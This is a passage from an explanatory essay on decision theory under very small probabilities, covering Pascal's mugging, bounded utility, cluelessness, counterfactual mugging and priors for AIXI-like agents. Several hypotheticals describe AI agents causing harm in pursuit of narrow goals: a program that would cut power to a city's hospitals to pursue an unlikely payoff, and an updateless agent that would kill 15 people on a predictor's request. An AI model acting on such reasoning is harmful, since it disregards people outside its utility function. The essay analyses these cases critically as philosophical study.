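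Each person in this argument just compares two chances of staying alive and doesn't have to weigh the size of a benefit against its probability, so even people who ignore tiny probabilities in their own lives could accept the argument. But if infinitely many people might exist, Kowalczyk's premises contradict one another, much as Russell's do. Kowalczyk would restrict either the principle about improving everyone's chances or the principle that two options are equally good if their outcomes are equally good in every possible state of the world. He suggests that there is no fact about which to restrict, and that fanaticism about rescues is true either way. A drawback of this view is that some questions about infinite populations have no definite answer, and arguments about them may be merely verbal.

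Kowalczyk also suggests why people hesitate. Suppose a reliable expert says that a small donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives, which is 1.25 lives in expectation. If the expert's probability could be wrong by just 1 in 100 quadrillion, the expected number could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25, so a sensible person would be unsure whether the donation was better than saving one life. This explanation works for close cases, but it doesn't help the donor with the mugger. He can raise his promise until the expected value is high enough even at the lowest probability she considers reasonable, unless that probability is zero.

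### Neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical

One can reject fanaticism without accepting anti-fanaticism, the view that a sure gain must sometimes be preferred to a tiny chance of any prize, however large. Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that anti-fanaticism faces serious problems if it covers realistic choices.

In the mugging, the prize has almost no chance of happening if the donor doesn't pay. Real choices are rarely like this. For example, a voter's candidate might have a 50% chance of winning without her vote and a very slightly higher chance with it. People who dislike fanaticism usually think it is permissible for her to choose an hour of television instead, which improves her life whoever wins. An anti-fanatical rule that agrees with them has to limit the weight given to small *changes* in probability, whatever the starting probability.

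Tarsney proves that such a rule leads to circular preferences. Suppose an agent always prefers one extra unit of value for certain to a change of 1 in 1,000 in the probability of any prize. It holds a ticket in a draw with 1,000 equally likely results, each paying 1,001 units. Someone offers to raise every payment by 1 if the agent lets the payment for result 1 fall by 1,001. The agent accepts, because it gains a unit for certain and the loss affects only one result in a thousand. It then accepts the same offer for each of the other results in turn. After 1,000 trades, every result pays 1,000, so the agent has exchanged a certain 1,001 units for a certain 1,000, which it likes less.

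The proof assumes that every outcome could be at least slightly better, that a better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse one for certain, and that preferences shouldn't be circular. An agent that ignored only changes in probability below 10⁻¹⁵ would be hard to exploit, because completing the circle would take at least 10¹⁵ trades. Tarsney still considers circular preferences too serious a flaw to accept.

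He suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should instead give up *completeness*, the requirement that an agent either prefer one of any two options or find them equally good. His agent starts with no preference about most of the trades. It treats each trade it makes as a commitment, so it refuses the last one, because accepting would certainly leave it with less than it started with. But by then, 999 of the results give 999 units and one gives 2,000. The agent has avoided a certain loss but is still 99.9% likely to end up with less than its original 1,001 units.

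Tarsney doesn't claim to have answered the arguments for fanaticism. In the chain of trades, an agent with incomplete preferences could hold that some steps aren't improvements without holding that any step makes things worse. It would then have no preference between paying the mugger and refusing, so this response doesn't give it a reason to refuse.

### A ceiling on utility

A more common way to stop unlikely worlds from dominating is to put a ceiling on the utility function. Better outcomes still have higher utilities, but the utilities never exceed some limit. One such function, for x happy lives, is

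U(x) = x / (x + 1,000)

A thousand lives have a utility of 0.5, and no number of lives has a utility as high as 1. If the donor starts from zero, saving one life is worth about 0.001, while the mugger's offer is worth less than 10⁻²⁰ however many lives he promises, so she keeps her money.

But this function makes her choices depend on ancient Egypt. Suppose she can either save 1,000 lives for certain or take a 1% chance of saving 10¹².

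| Happy lives in the past | Utility gained by saving 1,000 | Expected utility gained from the 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | About 0.000001 | About 0.00001 |

She should save the 1,000 if the past was empty, but take the gamble if it contained a million happy lives. Christiano, who favours a limit of this kind, acknowledges another drawback. He might care twice as much about a universe of 10³⁰ people as about one of 10²⁰, or only slightly more, but not ten billion times as much. He therefore cares less about each life in the larger universe.

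Russell describes a bounded function that avoids the problem with Egypt, U(n) = −2⁻ⁿ for n happy lives. Each extra life halves the distance to the ceiling at 0. Adding people to the past multiplies every utility by the same positive number, so it never changes the ranking. But if the formula also covers unhappy lives, counted as negative numbers, utility has no lower limit. Twenty unhappy lives have a utility of −2²⁰, about −1.05 million, and 40 have −2⁴⁰, about −1.1 trillion. A one-in-a-million risk of 40 unhappy lives is therefore worse than a certainty of 20, so the agent is fanatical about losses. Another solution is to give nearby and distant events separate ceilings and add the two utilities. Egypt then doesn't affect the ranking, but either region can get so close to its ceiling that further improvements there add almost no utility.

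Tarsney points out that even a ceiling doesn't remove the influence of small changes in probability. With the first function, suppose the future will contain either no happy lives or 10¹², and the choice is between adding one life for certain and making the good future slightly more likely. If the good future would otherwise be impossible, the increase in its probability has to be more than about 1 in 1,000 to be worth choosing. If it is already 99% likely, an increase of about 1 in 100,000 is enough, because the extra life will almost certainly arrive in a world already close to the ceiling.

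The function could block this as well by becoming completely flat. For example, every world at least as good as a trillion long and happy lives could have the same maximum utility. The agent would then see no reason to choose two trillion such lives over one trillion, even if it had to give up nothing to get them. Tarsney doesn't find this at all plausible.

### Ignoring small probabilities

The donor could also ignore any possibility less likely than some threshold, such as one in a million. The simplest form of this rule fails in a lottery with ten million tickets and a different prize for each, because every outcome falls below the threshold and the donor has nothing left to evaluate.

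A better version, much like the anti-Pascaline agent's floor and ceiling, ignores the best and worst outcomes of each option up to a total probability of, say, 0.01% at each end. The mugger's promise falls within the best 0.01%, so the rule ignores it. But the rule would still give full expected value to a donation that reduced a 50% chance of humanity dying out soon by one in a trillion, because both survival and extinction are far too likely to ignore. A rule that also ignored such small differences in probability would produce the same circular preferences as in the draw with 1,000 results.

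One of the two main justifications for a threshold comes from the philosopher Nicholas Smith. He argues that people cannot calculate probabilities with unlimited precision, so a rule that lets them ignore outcomes with a probability of zero must also let them ignore outcomes with a probability very close to zero. Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need a margin of error too. On Smith's reasoning, if people may ignore probabilities below ε, they may also ignore those below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually all probabilities.

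The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that maximising expected value works well only over a very long run of choices, and that people don't live long enough for their long shots to succeed. Wilkinson thinks this is somewhat persuasive when people choose for their own benefit. But how well the world goes depends on the choices of a vast number of people, and if enough of them take independent long shots, some will probably succeed.

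### A leverage penalty

The remaining approach changes the donor's beliefs rather than her utility function. In a world where one person's choice decides the fate of 10²³ others, nearly everyone is one of the others, so before hearing any evidence, the donor should perhaps think it extremely unlikely that she is the one who decides. A *leverage penalty* caps the probability that a person's choice affects N people at about 1/N. The mugger's promise of 10²³ lives then has a probability of at most 10⁻²³, so it is worth at most one life in expectation, and less once she allows for the chance that he is lying. Promising more lives doesn't help him, because the penalty grows with the number he promises.

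An agent that considers simple worlds more likely, as AIXI does, doesn't apply this penalty automatically. A very short program can describe an enormous number, so a world with enormous stakes can be nearly as simple as an ordinary one.

Christiano objects that the penalty deals only with the donor's special position. If a world can contain an enormous number of people who depend on one choice, it can also contain an enormous number of people who make ordinary choices for similar reasons. When one of them decides whether to eat a sandwich, so do the others, and the total stakes are just as vast. The penalty doesn't apply, because none of them is in an unusual position. (This assumes that an agent should take account of everyone who reasons as it does, which causal decision theorists would dispute.)

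Many people believe, based on physics and history, that perhaps 10⁵⁰ future lives depend on what we do now. He also argues that under a strict penalty, this belief would require evidence strong enough to overcome odds of 10⁵⁰ to 1, which normal observations could hardly provide. Even if huge stakes are improbable, people still have preferences about them in thought experiments. If those preferences contradict one another, making the situations less likely doesn't resolve the contradiction.

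Christiano suggests a less extreme argument for a similar conclusion. A world big enough to contain 10²³ people whose lives depend on one choice probably also contains a great many people who wrongly believe they are making such a choice. If 10²³ of them each give up the chance to save one life, their mistakes lose as many lives as the one correct decision saves. A policy of paying muggers might therefore do no good overall, although a person with ordinary evidence that her choice was pivotal could still act on it.

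### When expected utility has no value

For some agents, the problem is worse than a bad recommendation. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) considers agents that, like AIXI, give every computable environment some probability. It assumes that a program can calculate a minimum probability for each environment, that the agent's utility function has no upper limit, and that a program can find percepts with as much utility as we like. Under these assumptions, it proves that the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined.

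The reason is that utilities can grow faster than probabilities shrink. Put all computer programs in a numbered list, and let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs prints before stopping. No program can calculate, for every n, a limit that B(n) stays below. If one could, another program could look up its own position in the list, calculate the limit there and print a larger number, so B would exceed the limit at that position.

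For each program that prints a number, there is an environment that reproduces everything the agent has seen so far and then shows it something with at least that much utility. The probabilities of these environments may shrink further down the list, but no faster than a program can calculate. B repeatedly outgrows this decline, so utility multiplied by probability is at least 1 in infinitely many environments, and the sum of these terms is infinite. If utility has no lower limit either, there are also infinitely many large negative terms, and the total is undefined.

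The agent's actions have no effect in the environments used in this proof, so the agent could normally leave these environments out when comparing its policies. But each has a counterpart that gives the same utility only if the agent's next action is 1, and another that gives it only if the action is 0. The same reasoning applies to these counterparts, so the difference between the two actions has no definite value.

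A ceiling and a floor on utility avoid the problem. A leverage penalty could avoid it only by breaking the assumption about minimum probabilities, in which case no program could calculate how small the penalised probabilities might be. De Blanc thinks his most questionable assumption is that utility depends only on the agent's percepts. He compares this to caring about your perception of your family and friends rather than about the people themselves.

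### Acting without giving anything up

None of this changes what the radio operator with the unreliable transmitter should do. Sending the ship north is never worse than staying silent and may save more sailors, so he should do it. A bounded utility function gives the same answer, as does stochastic dominance alone, or a rule that ignores small probabilities but uses the ignored outcomes to break ties. The operator doesn't need to be a fanatic to send the message, and would send it even if it could save only one extra sailor.

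An agent whose influence is tiny in *every* world doesn't need vast stakes either, because rescaling its utilities turns its decision into an ordinary choice. The better option may be almost certain to do some good.

The donor who pays the mugger gives up a life she could have saved, so in nearly every world she considers possible, someone dies because of her choice. Only an enormous prize in the remaining worlds could make up for that. The radio operator's situation would be closer to hers if sending a message used battery power worth a hundredth of a survivor. He would then need to expect more than ten extra survivors if the transmitter worked, given a 1 in 1,000 chance of being heard, or more than 10¹⁸ given a chance of 10⁻²⁰.

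## How can a policy that does good in one possible world do harm in another?

In the mugging, the donor stood to lose only one life, but other acts are riskier. An act that does great good in one unlikely world may do even greater harm in another. For example, an AIXI might sell its own processor because some model implies that it doesn't need one.

Suppose a health officer can add a preventive drug to a town's water. In World A, no epidemic is coming, and the drug's only effect is one fatal allergic reaction. In World B, an epidemic is coming, and the drug saves 1,000 lives. In World C, the drug reacts with the town's pipes and forms a poison that kills 20,000 people. The table compares adding the drug with doing nothing, so doing nothing scores 0 in all three worlds.

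| Possible world | Probability | Lives gained or lost | Probability × lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no epidemic | 0.989 | −1 | −0.989 |
| B: epidemic | 0.01 | +1,000 | +10 |
| C: poison | 0.001 | −20,000 | −20 |
| Total | | | −10.989 |

If the officer considers only Worlds A and B, the total is +9.011 and she adds the drug. If she includes World C, the total is −10.989 and she should do nothing, because World C is ten times less probable than World B but her influence there is twenty times as large. If any change in World C's probability were offset by an opposite change in World A's, the drug would be worth adding only if World C's probability were below about 0.00045, or 1 in 2,200.

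### Small losses in likely worlds

The drug could do more harm than good even if World C were impossible. If nobody were allergic, World A would be unaffectable and the officer could leave it out, as the walker left out the flood. But the drug kills someone there, so it is worth adding only if World B is probable enough to make up for that death. With only these two worlds, the probability of an epidemic must be above 1 in 1,001.

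An officer who acted as if an epidemic were certain would ignore this limit. She would add the drug even if the chance of an epidemic were one in a million, although the drug would then save 0.001 lives on average and almost certainly kill someone.

Small losses also add up when many people follow the same policy. Suppose 1,000 towns each face the officer's choice, with the original probabilities, and what happens in one town is independent of the others. If they all add the drug, on average 989 towns lose one person each, 10 towns save 1,000 each, and one town loses 20,000, for a net loss of 10,989 lives. If instead all the towns have the same kind of pipes and face the same epidemic, they are all in the same world, whether A, B or C. The average loss is the same, but now there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that 20 million people die.

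### Rival gods

The best-known argument about unlikely worlds that favor opposite actions concerns Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that God might reward believers with infinite happiness, so anyone who gives God's existence a probability above zero should try to believe. The usual reply is that other gods might exist too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* quotes the French writer Denis Diderot's 1746 remark that "An Imam could reason just as well this way". It also describes an easy way to invent more gods, which is to imagine, for each number, a god who prefers contemplating that number to doing anything else.

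A rival god who rewards his own followers makes it harder to choose a religion but gives nobody a reason to stay an unbeliever. That reason would have to come from a god who reverses the effect of believing, such as one who saves only sceptics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mentions another, the "perverse master", who punishes people for wagering on him and rewards those who don't.

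Duncan argues in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* that the bare possibility of a sceptic's god doesn't defeat the wager, even though any chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected utility. He imagines two lottery tickets and an urn with one white ball and 999,999 black ones. One ticket wins if someone draws a black ball, and the other wins if someone draws the white one. Everyone would choose the first ticket if the prize were a million dollars, and it would be absurd to become indifferent because the prize was infinite.

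Duncan therefore replaces the infinite reward with a finite one, H, which can be as large as we like. Let p(b) be the probability of a god who saves only believers of a certain kind, and p(s) the probability of a god who saves only sceptics. Belief of that kind has a higher expected utility than unbelief if

p(b) − p(s) > f / H

where f is an ordinary finite number that measures what the believer gives up in worldly terms. Since H is enormous, f / H is practically zero, and the more probable god wins by however small a margin. If p(b) is 0.00002 and p(s) is 0.00001, belief is far better, although neither god is at all likely to exist.

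The wager then depends on which god is more probable. Duncan thinks scripture provides extremely weak evidence for a god who saves only Christians. But he also thinks it would be unjust for a god to give people too little evidence and then save only those who believed anyway. Saving only those who respected the lack of evidence would be slightly less unjust, because it would at least reward a virtue, and this favours the sceptic's god. Duncan concludes that both probabilities are a small fraction of 1% and that nobody can reliably judge which is larger, so the wager gives no guidance.

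Other philosophers believe some gods are more likely to exist than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one proposal to dismiss gods who have no backing in any tradition, and another to favour an absolutely perfect god because perfection is a simpler hypothesis than a list of peculiar traits. Franklin argues that Pascal's readers in the Paris of 1660 took only Catholicism and atheism seriously. Saka replies that they knew about Judaism, Islam, ancient paganism and several kinds of Protestantism, and could easily have imagined more.

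### Do the possibilities cancel?

If the worlds where an act does vast good exactly balanced the worlds where it does vast harm, the agent could ignore both. But a near balance might not be enough, as Christiano pointed out about AIXI's strange models. Suppose an act's chances of saving 10³⁰ lives and of causing 10³⁰ deaths differ by only 10⁻²⁵. That difference amounts to 100,000 lives in expectation, far more than the health officer could save with her drug.

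Exact balance is more plausible for the everyday side effects of an act. If the officer announces that she is treating the water, some people will stop to talk about it and leave home a minute later than they otherwise would. They will meet different people, and eventually different children will be born. One of those children may become a murderer or discover a cure for cancer. These effects could matter more than the epidemic, and something important will quite likely change. But the officer has no more reason to expect a murderer if she makes the announcement than if she doesn't.

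The philosopher James Lenman raised such effects as an objection to judging acts by their consequences, since we are almost entirely clueless about what those consequences will be. Greaves replies in *Cluelessness* that cases like the announcement are "simple" and cause no real problem, because the agent can reasonably treat the unforeseeable effects of each option as equally good in expectation. She is more concerned about "complex" cases. According to the EA Forum's entry on the subject, a case is complex if the agent has reasons to think that one act would systematically tend to have substantially better effects, other reasons to think the same of the alternative, and no clear way to weigh the two sets of reasons.

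Suppose the officer's drug is an antibiotic. Treating a whole town could breed resistant bacteria, which might kill many people in later decades. But preventing an epidemic could reduce the use of stronger antibiotics and so slow the spread of resistance. She can't treat these effects as equal just because she doesn't know which is greater, since there is separate evidence for each.

The original example becomes a complex case if the officer can't settle on a probability for World C. Some evidence about the pipes might support a probability of 0.0001 and other evidence 0.001. On average, the drug would save about 7 lives at the lower probability but cause a net loss of about 11 at the higher one, and the expected utility formula doesn't determine which probability she should use.

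*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a more serious problem than she believes. If so, even the effects of the chance meetings after the announcement might not cancel out as she suggests.

### Different priors

Two people can want exactly the same things and still favour different policies. Suppose the officer gives World C a probability of 0.001 and her deputy gives it 0.0001. Adding the drug then loses about 11 lives in expectation by the officer's estimate and saves about 7 by her deputy's. Each is right by their own probabilities, and each thinks the other's policy would cause needless deaths. If either can add the drug without the other's consent, the one who is more optimistic about it decides for the whole town.

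An outsider who sees only what the officer and the deputy choose can't tell that they disagree about the probability rather than the size of the loss, because their choices depend on the two multiplied together. A deputy who accepted the officer's probability of 0.001 but believed that the poison would kill only 2,000 people would also expect to save about 7 lives.

More evidence usually brings people's probabilities closer together. If engineers dig up a pipe and find that it can't react with the drug, both officials will stop worrying about World C. But some policies prevent an agent from collecting the evidence that would change its mind, so two agents may keep their different priors indefinitely.

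### Harm that the agent does not count

The conflict can also be between the agent and other people. Suppose the officer cares only about the town, and all the deaths in Worlds A and C would occur in villages downstream. Then she can't affect anything she cares about in those two worlds. In expectation, adding the drug saves 10 lives in the town and loses 20.989 in the villages.

She may know that she is probably in World A, and may understand how the poison would form in World C, but those facts don't affect her ranking. Her choice therefore doesn't come from a mistake about probability. She would still add the drug if the chance of an epidemic fell from 1 in 100 to 1 in a billion, because she has nothing to lose in the other worlds, even though someone in the villages would almost certainly die.

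Agents with hard-to-influence values are especially likely to behave like this, since they assign most of their probability to worlds where they have little or nothing to lose. A program whose only goal is to save the Library of Alexandria might assign a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ to a world where a huge experiment could change the past. The program would run the experiment even if it needed all of a city's electricity. The city's hospitals would lose power in every world, but the program's utility function doesn't include them.

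### Testing first

So far, the officer has had to do the same thing in all three worlds because she can't tell them apart. Suppose she can first run a perfect test, but the delay causes 0.1 additional deaths on average. She can then add the drug in World B and do nothing in Worlds A and C.

0.01 × 1,000 − 0.1 = 9.9

This is better than either doing nothing or adding the drug without a test. The same policy does good in World B without poisoning anyone in World C, because under it she acts differently in each.

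A test can be useful without identifying every world, depending on which worlds it tells apart. A test that detects only World C lets her add the drug in Worlds A and B, which is worth 9.011 − 0.1 = 8.911. A test that detects only World A is useless, because she would do nothing whatever the result. If it rules out World A, the chance of World B rises to 10 in 11 and that of World C to 1 in 11, so adding the drug would mean an expected loss of about 909 lives.

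The test doesn't have to be perfect, either. Suppose it always identifies Worlds A and B correctly but misidentifies World C as World B with probability q. Testing first is then worth 10 − 20q − 0.1, which is better than doing nothing if q is less than 0.495. Even a fairly poor test of the pipes would be worth having, because without it the officer would have to give up the benefits in World B.

The officer who cares only about the town wouldn't pay for any of these tests, because she expects to save 10 lives in the town without one and at most 9.9 with one (if the cost falls on the town). She would use a test only if it were free, and even if it revealed World C, she would be indifferent between poisoning the villages and doing nothing. Someone who cares about the villages would have to require her to test the pipes and to act on the result.

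### When the agent already knows which world it is in

The conflict can remain even after a perfect observation. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* describes a being called Omega, which is completely honest and can predict what anyone would do. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. You learn all this only after the coin has landed tails.

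| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, paying is clearly the better policy, but once you know the coin landed tails, paying gets you nothing. The health officer could behave differently in each world because what she did in World A had no effect on World B. Here, your policy for tails determines what you would have received after heads.

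According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing. *Updateless decision theory* recommends paying. Under this theory, an agent chooses the policy that looks best by its prior and follows it whatever it observes. The agent's actions can still depend on its observations, but it still cares about heads after seeing tails.

A causal decision theorist who heard about the game before the toss could sign a contract that would make her lose $1,000 if she refused to pay. Omega would then predict that she would pay. But she hears about the game only after the toss, when it is too late to sign. Supporters of paying say that she should be the kind of person who doesn't need the contract. Their critics reply that the coin has already landed, that Omega will never return, and that paying can't bring any benefit.

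One commenter compares the case to a neighbour spending $100 on a lottery ticket for you while you are out. The ticket has a one in two chance of winning $10,000, but it loses. Most people would probably feel that they owed the neighbour $100. Others object that people repay neighbours partly to keep their friendship and to encourage similar favours, and neither reason applies to Omega.

Forum writers also discuss a symmetrical version in which Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid after the other result. Someone who always pays gains $9,900, and someone who always refuses gains nothing. Caring about the other result can therefore leave an agent better off in every world, whereas in the original version the agent that pays ends up worse off in the world where it pays.

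### Losses that pay for gains elsewhere

The health officer could face the same problem. Suppose that in World B the manufacturer will send the drug only if it correctly predicts that she would have used it in World A too. She runs the perfect test and finds that she is in World A. If her policy is to add the drug even there, one person dies in World A, but the town gets the drug in World B. Including the cost of the test, this policy is worth 8.911 lives. If her policy is to do nothing in World A, she never gets the drug in World B, where she needs it. An updateless officer would add the drug in World A, knowing that it would kill someone and save nobody in that world.

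Commenters on *Counterfactual Mugging* also propose versions with higher stakes. In one, Omega asks the agent to kill 15 people, and would have explained how to build a safe and friendly AI if the coin had landed the other way. If that explanation would have saved 1,000 lives, the policy of obeying Omega saves an average of 492.5 lives. Some commenters accept this conclusion. One objects that a person who seems to face this choice has more likely gone insane, and so has good reason to distrust the evidence. But if everyone knows that Omega exists and keeps its promises, the objection fails, and an updateless agent would kill the 15 people even though the coin landed the wrong way for it to get the explanation.

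Updateless agents also face a version of the rival gods. Another commenter imagines No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who *would have refused* to pay Omega. Let p be the probability of meeting No-mega rather than Omega. Paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) on average and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better if p is less than about 33%. (A commenter's calculation gives 31%, because it uses a price of $1,000 instead of $100.) Because an updateless agent keeps using the probabilities it started with, No-mega can affect what it does even after Omega has appeared.

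A policy can also do harm in a world that it makes less likely. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives an example in which an AI trades on the stock market, and a researcher who can predict its behaviour has written a virus that would crash the market. If the virus goes off, the AI and the researcher each lose at least $150 million. The AI can stop it by paying the researcher $100 million. The researcher dislikes risk and will release the virus only if he is quite sure that the AI will pay.

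A causal decision theorist would pay once the virus was in place, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can predict this, so he releases the virus. An AI whose policy is to refuse would lose more if the virus were in place, but the researcher can predict the refusal too, so he doesn't release it.

Refusing to pay might do harm if the researcher sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose he always threatens an AI that would pay, and has probability q of threatening an AI that would refuse. Paying always costs the AI $100 million, and refusing costs it $150 million × q on average, so refusing is better for the AI as long as q is below two-thirds. But everyone else with money in the market also suffers if the virus goes off. An AI that counted only its own losses could choose to refuse even if the risk to others was much too high.

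### A prior for every policy

An updateless agent relies on its prior for every choice, so a bad prior can do lasting damage. A bad prior can also do lasting damage in ordinary AIXI, even though AIXI learns from what it observes. Leike and Hutter show that *universal priors*, which give every computable environment some probability, can justify almost any behaviour.

Leike and Hutter's *indifference prior* makes all policies equally good for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. They construct a programming language in which each program starts with m extra bits, one for each step. The environment receives the action the agent chose if the bit for that step is 0, and the opposite action if it is 1.

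All strings of extra bits have the same weight. So if pressing the left button earns a reward in one environment, pressing the right button earns it in another, equally probable environment. The agent can't learn the pattern as it goes, because each step has its own bit. It may have influence in all these environments, but it is as indifferent as the AI that cared about the position of every molecule.

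This exact balance is hard to achieve. The shortest program in the new language has more than m bits, and the result no longer holds if the agent's lifetime increases while the language stays the same.

Leike and Hutter's *dogmatic prior* keeps the agent on one fixed policy, which can be any policy a computer could follow, including "do nothing". They add an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever deviates, it goes to "hell", where its reward is 0 forever. They give this environment 1/ε times as much weight as the ordinary universal mixture of environments, where ε is a small number.

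Suppose ε is 0.01, rewards run from 0 to 1, and the agent expects to earn an average of 0.1 by doing nothing. It is about 99% sure that any other action would lead to hell. Even if ordinary environments gave the maximum reward for acting, its expected reward from acting would be less than 0.01, so it does nothing. It can't learn that there is no hell, because worlds with and without hell look identical until it acts. It will reconsider only if its expected reward from doing nothing falls to about 0.01 or below.

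Leike and Hutter also give the example of an agent that earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 for each mistake. A dogmatic prior can keep it on a policy that gets only every third bit right, which earns an average of 1/3. Guessing at random would earn 1/2. (An agent that cares only about its next reward is immune, because it isn't deterred by the threat of later punishment.)

The dogmatic policy would be excellent if hell existed, but an agent that followed it in an ordinary environment could miss nearly all the reward it might have earned. The agent doesn't regard hell as unlikely, but someone with a different prior would, and would think the agent was giving up rewards to avoid an imaginary punishment.

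### Good by one prior and bad by another

Leike and Hutter use these constructions to examine a proposed measure of intelligence, the average reward that a policy earns across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. But whatever prior the measure uses, AIXI would score almost as badly as possible if it used a certain other prior. And any version of AIXI scores almost 0 on some version of the measure, while other policies score almost 1. That version puts nearly all the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to "heaven", with a reward of 1 forever. With some priors in the measure, "do nothing" also scores almost as high as any policy can.

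*Pareto optimality* is a standard for policies that doesn't depend on probabilities. A policy meets it if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Researchers had proved that AIXI meets this standard, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy does if the environments include all the computable ones.

If policy Y does better than policy X in one environment, it does worse in another. For Y to do better, the two policies must choose different actions in some situation, and the difference must affect the agent's reward. A simple program can reproduce the events that lead up to that situation, then give a reward of 1 forever to an agent that takes X's action and 0 forever to one that takes Y's, so Y does worse than X in that environment.

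In the health officer's three worlds, some policies are plainly bad. For example, she could run the perfect test and then add the drug only in Worlds A and C. This would score −1.1 in World A, −0.1 in World B and −20,000.1 in World C, so doing nothing would be better in all three. But if she must consider all computable environments, one of them will reward her forever for choosing this absurd policy and punish her for doing nothing, so Pareto optimality no longer rules it out.

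Describing a possible world where a policy would do well therefore doesn't justify the policy, because every policy, including never acting, does well in some possible world. The policy's defenders also have to give a reason to think that the world they describe is more probable than the worlds where the policy does harm, or that more is at stake there. The theorem doesn't imply that all policies are equally good, because Pareto optimality doesn't depend on probabilities. Given the officer's probabilities, adding the drug without a test still leads to an expected loss of 10.989 lives. A policy aimed at an unlikely world can be sensible if that world's probability is well supported, for example if records showed that one year in a hundred had an epidemic.

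### How strange are the bad priors?

Leike and Hutter call the languages behind both priors unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural language for AIXI. One idea is to require that a short program can translate between the chosen language and a standard one. That would count against the indifference prior for a long-lived agent, because translating into its language can take one extra bit for each step of the agent's life. The dogmatic prior is harder to exclude. With ε at 0.01, translating from the standard language takes at most 7 extra bits, and the translation back can also be short if the policy is as simple as "do nothing". The requirement also doesn't specify which language should be the standard.

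Another remedy is to make the agent explore by sometimes trying actions that look bad under its prior. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent called BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whatever universal prior it starts with. It would eventually break the dogmatic rule and find that nothing terrible happened.

But BayesExp has no safe way to find out. The health officer can test the pipes before she puts anything in the water, whereas an agent may have to take an action to learn whether it leads to hell. BayesExp sometimes has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet its performance standard by falling into a trap it can never leave, since even a very low reward may be the best available there. The difficulty largely disappears in environments where the agent can always recover from its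 mistakes. Leike and Hutter note that in one well-studied class of these, an agent that maximises expected reward eventually performs as well as possible, provided it looks further and further ahead over time.

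## Is it safe to plan only for the worlds where one can make a difference?

An agent can leave worlds it cannot affect out of its decisions. Some people turn this into general advice to plan for the worlds where one can make a difference and ignore the rest. This advice appears in one argument about whether anything matters and in another about how to work on a problem that may be hopeless.

### The realist's wager

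*Non-naturalist normative realism*, or realism for short, is the view that some facts about what people should do don't depend on what anyone thinks and aren't just facts about the natural world. Some people doubt that such facts exist but also believe that nothing would matter without them. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that if all facts were natural facts, he and many other moral philosophers would have wasted much of their lives. *Nihilism* is the view that there are no facts about what matters.

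The *realist's wager* is to act as if realism were true, however unlikely it is. The argument is that if realism is false, nothing matters, so nothing is lost. This is effective disbelief in nihilism, so the wagerer can still think nihilism is probably true. Carlsmith, who rejects the wager in *Against the normative realist's wager*, mentions a friend who overlooked this. Betting on realism provides no evidence against evolution, but the friend wondered whether to become less confident in evolution because the evolutionary origins of our moral beliefs are a problem for realism.

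Carlsmith tests the wager with an imaginary angel called Martha, who knows whether realism is true. She offers to give you $100 if it is, and to burn you, your family and a hundred innocent children alive if it isn't. Carlsmith would refuse this deal, but a wagerer who gives realism a probability of 1% and nihilism 99% would value it at $1, ignoring the burning because it happens only where nothing matters.

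One reply is that these probabilities leave out a third view, on which natural facts are all there is and things matter anyway. If $5,000 saves a life, $100 is worth a fiftieth of a life, and a 1% chance of $100 is worth 0.0002 lives. If the third view is true, the deal kills at least 100 people. The wagerer should therefore refuse if she gives that view a probability above 2 in a million. Carlsmith doubts that anyone should be so sure the view is false, given that it is hard even to say what the debate is about.

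He also offers a less extreme choice between a red button that saves one life if realism is true and a blue button that saves N lives if it is false. Suppose realism has a probability of 10%, the third view 1% and nihilism 89%. Someone who ignores nihilism should be indifferent when N is 10, because the third view is a tenth as likely as realism. Some wagerers also think that each life matters more if realism is true, and Carlsmith calls this extra weight "oomph". If lives count ten times as much under realism, the buttons are equally good when N is 100.

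| Button | Average lives saved | Average if nihilist worlds count for nothing | The same, with lives counting tenfold under realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, 1 life | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Blue, 9 lives | 8.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Blue, 99 lives | 89.1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

With the extra weight, a wagerer presses red even though blue would save 89 more lives on average. Carlsmith would press blue even if it gave only a 50% chance of saving one life when realism was false.

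The extra weight is hard to justify if the wagerer holds the same ethical theory either way. A total utilitarian who thinks ten lives are ten times as good as one, with or without realism, can say that a life matters equally in both cases. Multiplying all the utilities in one theory by ten changes nothing for someone certain of that theory, but it changes a great deal for someone who divides her confidence between two. Giving realism extra weight also invites a version of Pascal's mugging, since God's commands might carry more weight than the realist's facts, and an imaginary monster could claim even more for its own. Some people think that what we do matters infinitely less without realism, in which case any probability of realism above zero is enough to determine every decision.

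### Would nothing be lost?

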